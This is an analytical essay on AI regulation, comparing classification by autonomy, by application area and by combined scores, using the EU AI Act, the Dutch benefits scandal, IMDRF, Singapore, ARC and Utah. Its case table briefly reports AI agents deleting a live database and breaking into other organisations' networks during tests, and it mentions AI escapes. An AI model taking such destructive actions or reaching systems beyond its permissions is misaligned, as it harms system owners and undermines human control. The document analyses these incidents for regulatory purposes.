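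The AI Office has begun to use its powers by sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It sent them after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Such requests may be the AI Office's most practical power over a model in testing, because they don't depend on withdrawing anything from the market, but they come after the harm.

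Victims may have to rely on other laws. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, says that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in protection when AI companies' experiments harm people or businesses. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori questions whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want an escape, or whether regulators should assess what the company did to prevent one.

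### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A system can contribute to far more serious harm without acting alone. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros per family. Many fell into debt, and the authorities placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

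From 2013 the tax authority used software that gave applications a risk score and learned from past cases. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but the software did not show them why a score was high.

On the 1978 scale, this software would be at about level 3 or 4, because it narrowed down the cases and left the decision to an official. It had no tools and did not pursue a goal over several steps, so it would not count as an agent. A regulator who sorted by autonomy would have ranked it near the bottom.

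The system would very probably be high-risk under the AI Act. The act's essential services area covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim benefits, and software that profiles people cannot use the exemption for minor tasks. The authority would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the provider would have to check the data for bias. Both duties directly address the use of nationality. The human oversight duty might have achieved less, because officials were already reviewing the cases. An official who sees a high score without the reasons for it can easily take it as evidence of fraud.

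Much of the cause would have remained even under the high-risk duties. The authority read the benefits law so strictly that parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake or a missing payment, and some fraud investigations began without the software. Better software would have put fewer innocent families through this process without making it fairer.

### Misses and false alarms

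In the table, the high class is L5 for autonomy and the high-risk tier for application. The last three rows add harmless systems for comparison: the test agents that stayed within bounds, the Minecraft agent Voyager, and a general office assistant that its customers use only for writing emails.

| System | Harm | Sorted by autonomy | Sorted by application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | Deleted a live database | Missed at its stated level, caught at its actual one | Missed |
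| OpenAI's test agents | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | Caught | Missed |
| Claude in tests | Entered several organisations' systems | Caught | Missed |
| Gemini in tests | Entered three companies' systems | Caught | Missed |
| Dutch risk-scoring software | Helped select families for wrongful fraud checks | Missed | Caught |
| Test agents that stayed within bounds | None | False alarm | Correctly low |
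| Voyager | None | False alarm | Correctly low |
| General office assistant | None | Correctly low | False alarm if its provider sets no limits on its use |

The EU's separate class for models with systemic risk would probably cover the models in the OpenAI, Claude and Gemini cases, if it applies during testing. It would not help with the Replit database loss, which was local, like the furniture shop's.

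The choice of cases explains why regulation by autonomy catches three or four of the five harmful systems and regulation by area of application catches one. Four of the five are agents, and people mostly hear about agents when they act without supervision. Five cases of biased hiring or lending software would have given the opposite result.

The agent cases are also not fully independent. Irregular's environments were involved in both the Claude and the Gemini incidents, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. The models in the OpenAI and Claude tests ran without their usual safeguards and had instructions to hack something, which is not how most customers use an agent. Only the Replit case comes from ordinary use, and it has the weakest evidence. Companies that have not searched their records may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

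A few selected cases can show that a scheme can miss a serious harm, and how. The Dutch case refutes the idea that low autonomy means low risk, and the Hugging Face case refutes the idea that a system with no sensitive use is safe. But the cases can't show how often either scheme fails, or how much each step up in autonomy adds to the risk. That would require harm rates for both closely supervised and unattended agents. Anthropic has published a count of incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts, but not how closely people supervised each run.

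## Rules that grade autonomy and application together

A regulator could grade a system on both its autonomy and its area of application. Medical regulators proposed a way to do this in 2014, and by 2026 Singapore, Utah and a private institute were each trying something similar with AI agents or AI prescribing.

### A grid for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) grades medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and by how much decisions about care depend on the software's output.

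| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The US Food and Drug Administration's page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* ranks software from category I, which has the lowest impact on patients or public health, to category IV, which has the highest. A condition is critical if the patient could die or suffer long-term disability without accurate and timely care. Output "treats or diagnoses" if it leads to action immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it only gives the doctor background or a list of options.

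Software that tells doctors whether a clot or a bleed caused a stroke is in category IV, because the drug that dissolves a clot can kill a patient who is bleeding. Software that only gathers a stroke patient's records is in category II, as is software that diagnoses mild acne.

Each category in the grid can be calculated by numbering the conditions from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical) and the roles from 1 (informs) to 3 (treats or diagnoses), adding the two numbers and subtracting 2, with a minimum of category I. One step in seriousness therefore counts as much as one step in the software's role. This equal weighting is a value judgement, and someone who cares more about preventing deaths could reasonably put the stroke program that gathers records above the acne program.

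The software's role also differs somewhat from its autonomy. If doctors act on the stroke program's diagnosis, the program stays in category IV even when a radiologist signs off on every scan. This makes it harder for a company to get a lower class by adding a nominal reviewer, but it also means that careful review doesn't lower the category.

The grid isn't binding. JD Supra's *IMDRF Releases International Framework* notes that it did not change the law in any member country, so a national regulator has to adopt it before companies have to follow it. A later IMDRF document on software risk, IMDRF (2025), adds detail that doesn't fit in the grid's nine cells, with examples of how particular software features create particular risks.

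### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote guidance specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses to deploying agents responsibly.

Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA advises organisations to assess the data an agent can access, the external systems it can reach, its level of autonomy and the complexity of its task. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) describes the matching precautions, which are to choose suitable uses for agents, limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and set checkpoints where a person must approve their actions.

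The furniture shop's coding agent would draw scrutiny on all four counts, since it can read customer records, reach the internet, run unattended and take hundreds of steps. The shop could reduce the hazard by giving the agent a copy of the website without the password to the live database, and by having the owner approve the final switch.

But IMDA lists factors to consider without providing a way to score them, so two firms could treat the same agent very differently. The framework is also voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If an agent causes damage, a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

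IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version adds case studies and advice on systems of several agents, agents bought from other companies, and people's tendency to trust automation too much.

### ARC's twelve scores

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026 by researchers at the Responsible AI Institute, uses a similar list of factors. An organisation scores its agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions.

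| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Carries out transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Other organisations' systems |
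| Blast radius | One user | The whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible, or sets off further effects |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or highly valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions |
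| Data egress paths | Tightly limited outputs | Many tools or external routes |

A rating of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, and so does a rating of L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Tier 2 starts when any dimension reaches 2 or the average reaches 1.5. But the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension reaches 2, so it never changes the tier. In effect, ARC sets the tier by the worst single rating, although its designers say that averaging helps to separate low risk from medium.

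Tier 1 calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds controls such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 can require outside validation, continuous monitoring and board approval. A system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

The paper scores a typical agent of each of seven types. Four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. An assistant that answers questions from a company's internal documents scores 1 on ten dimensions, but its memory of the current session and its access to the documents put it in Tier 2. A tool that advises doctors or bankers is in Tier 3 only because it handles regulated data, even though a person makes every decision.

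The designers expect critics to call this too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which turns doctor-patient conversations into notes, as a high-risk tool that has made Britain's National Health Service more efficient. They reply that no number of low scores should offset one high score, and that an early warning gives developers time to add safeguards.

ARC counts the area of application only indirectly. The organisation records its industry and whether the agent makes credit decisions, but neither affects the tier. ARC also has no separate dimension for the effect of the recruiter's tool on people's careers. The tool could reach Tier 3 if applicants' data counted as regulated, but only Tier 2 if the data counted as confidential.

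The paper reports no test of whether different people give the same agent the same scores, and its designers concede that scoring is subjective. Their own examples suggest this is a serious problem. They describe a transaction agent that can execute purchases and payments, which should earn a 3 for action authority under their rubric. They give it a 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, and it ends up in Tier 2. They also expect tools that only suggest code to be in Tier 1, but their scores put one in Tier 2. If the rubric's own designers depart from it, a company scoring its own agent will have considerable freedom to choose the scores that suit it. Cihon and colleagues' scorers also agreed least about agents' actions.

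ARC has no legal force, and the designers hope that organisations will build it into their procurement and approval processes.

### Earning autonomy in Utah

A regulator can also keep the application fixed and allow more autonomy as the system builds a record of safe use. Osogami proposed something like this for agents in general, and Utah is trying it with prescriptions.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules, such as the requirement to hold a medical licence, so that a company can test an AI service. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI handles only treatments that go on the skin and passes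 anything else to the company's clinicians.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
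| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | None given |

On the 1978 scale, the AI moves from level 5, where it needs approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then reports. To advance a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These stages bind the company, unlike the IMDRF grid, Singapore's framework and ARC. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the safeguards in its proposal and bars it from using the waiver for any other service. Nolla cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes, and cannot imply that Utah endorses its product.

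The early stages are too small to detect rare harms. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), and with 500 patients it could still be about 0.6%. This is tolerable for acne cream, which seldom does lasting damage, but would not be for a heart drug. The agreement threshold has a similar weakness, because a disagreement over the strength of a cream counts the same as a missed allergy.

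In the third stage, mistakes may go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and two contain a dangerous mistake. A 10% sample will include, on average, one such mistake every five months. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch some of the others sooner, but only after the patient has used the product.

### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already agreed in January 2026 to let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians are to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. A longer trial makes sense because some of the drugs treat diabetes and depression, which are more serious than acne.

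In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, and it pointed out that it could change or cancel the pilot at any time (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state involved board members in designing the acne pilot.

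After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its first phase after seven months, so the stages appear to hold a company back.

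The evidence for moving on comes largely from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, physicians agreed with the AI's renewal decisions in 91% of cases, or 97% after review by a second physician. Only the second figure would meet Nolla's 95% standard. A regulator therefore has to specify how a company measures agreement as well as the level of agreement required.

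### Scoring three agents

How a regulator combines scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Consider three hypothetical agents:

- A travel agent books trips with a company card. Travellers see each booking afterwards and can usually cancel it for a fee.
- A prescribing agent drafts prescriptions for heart drugs. It can do nothing else, and a physician approves every draft.
- A cloud administration agent manages a company's servers and can change or delete most of them. Backups exist, and engineers get alerts but don't approve each step.

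The table scores each factor from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most dangerous. A high score for reversibility means harm is hard to undo, and a high score for intervention means a person is unlikely to step in.

| Agent | Severity | Reversibility | Permissions | Intervention | Sum | Product | Worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 3 |
| Prescribing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 20 | 5 |
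| Cloud administration | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 144 | 4 |

Adding the scores puts cloud administration first, prescribing second and travel booking last. Multiplying them keeps cloud administration first but drops prescribing below travel booking, because two of prescribing's scores are only 1. The worst-factor rule puts prescribing first because a wrong dose can kill.

Adding the scores suits scales on which each step means roughly a tenfold increase, as in ISO 26262. Multiplying them has no such justification, even though risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, because the severity scores here aren't proportional to harm. A death scores 5 and a missed flight scores 2, but a death is far more than two and a half times as bad.

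The methods also respond differently if a safeguard fails. Suppose the physician begins to approve drafts without reading them, and the prescribing agent's intervention score rises from 1 to 4. Its sum rises from 11 to 14, the same as cloud administration's, and its product quadruples to 80, but its worst factor stays at 5. A worst-factor rule is hard to game with a nominal reviewer, but it also gives a company no credit for hiring a real one. Sums and products do give credit for real oversight, but they depend on the intervention score, which outsiders can hardly check.

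### Objections to combined scores

Critics can say that the weights are arbitrary, and in the example they are. If severity counted five times as much as each of the other factors, the prescribing agent would outscore cloud administration 31 to 30. At four times they would tie, and no experiment has shown which weight is right. A defender can answer that a list of regulated uses also assigns weights, since the AI Act in effect gives full weight to a listed use and almost none to a coding agent's access to a live database. People can at least debate explicit weights, and regulators could revise them as they collect incident reports.

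Cost is a bigger problem for agents than for medical devices because agents' tools change often. Under ARC, an agent should be reassessed whenever its capabilities, tools or setting change. A company with 200 agents that each change once a month, at half a day per assessment, would need 1,200 working days a year, or five or six full-time staff. Regulators could reduce this work by exempting agents that can only read public data, and software could update the permissions score automatically. The cost of human review is harder to cut. If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes five minutes per case, the two approvals in Nolla's first stage cost $25, about five months of its $4.99 subscription, so the company has a strong financial reason to reach the later stages.

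Self-scoring is risky for that reason and because of the freedom ARC gives its users. Combined scores don't create this problem, since providers under the AI Act mostly classify their own systems too, but there are more chances to shade the result with twelve judgements than with one. A regulator could set the severity score for each type of use itself and check permissions against account settings and access logs. Utah's agreement provides for state-vetted auditors to receive de-identified patient data, which would let them check Nolla's figures.

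A list of uses should also give firms more legal certainty. A firm can read that ranking job applicants is high-risk, but it may not know whether an inspector will score its agent 2 or 3 for reversibility, and a court would be reluctant to uphold a fine that depended on one point. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because appliedAI found many systems it could not place under the drafts of the AI Act. Drone operators already work under a binding scheme that combines scores, though its inputs are easier to check than those for an AI agent. Utah's contract provides certainty by naming one company, one treatment and the conditions for each stage, but no regulator could negotiate such a contract for every agent.
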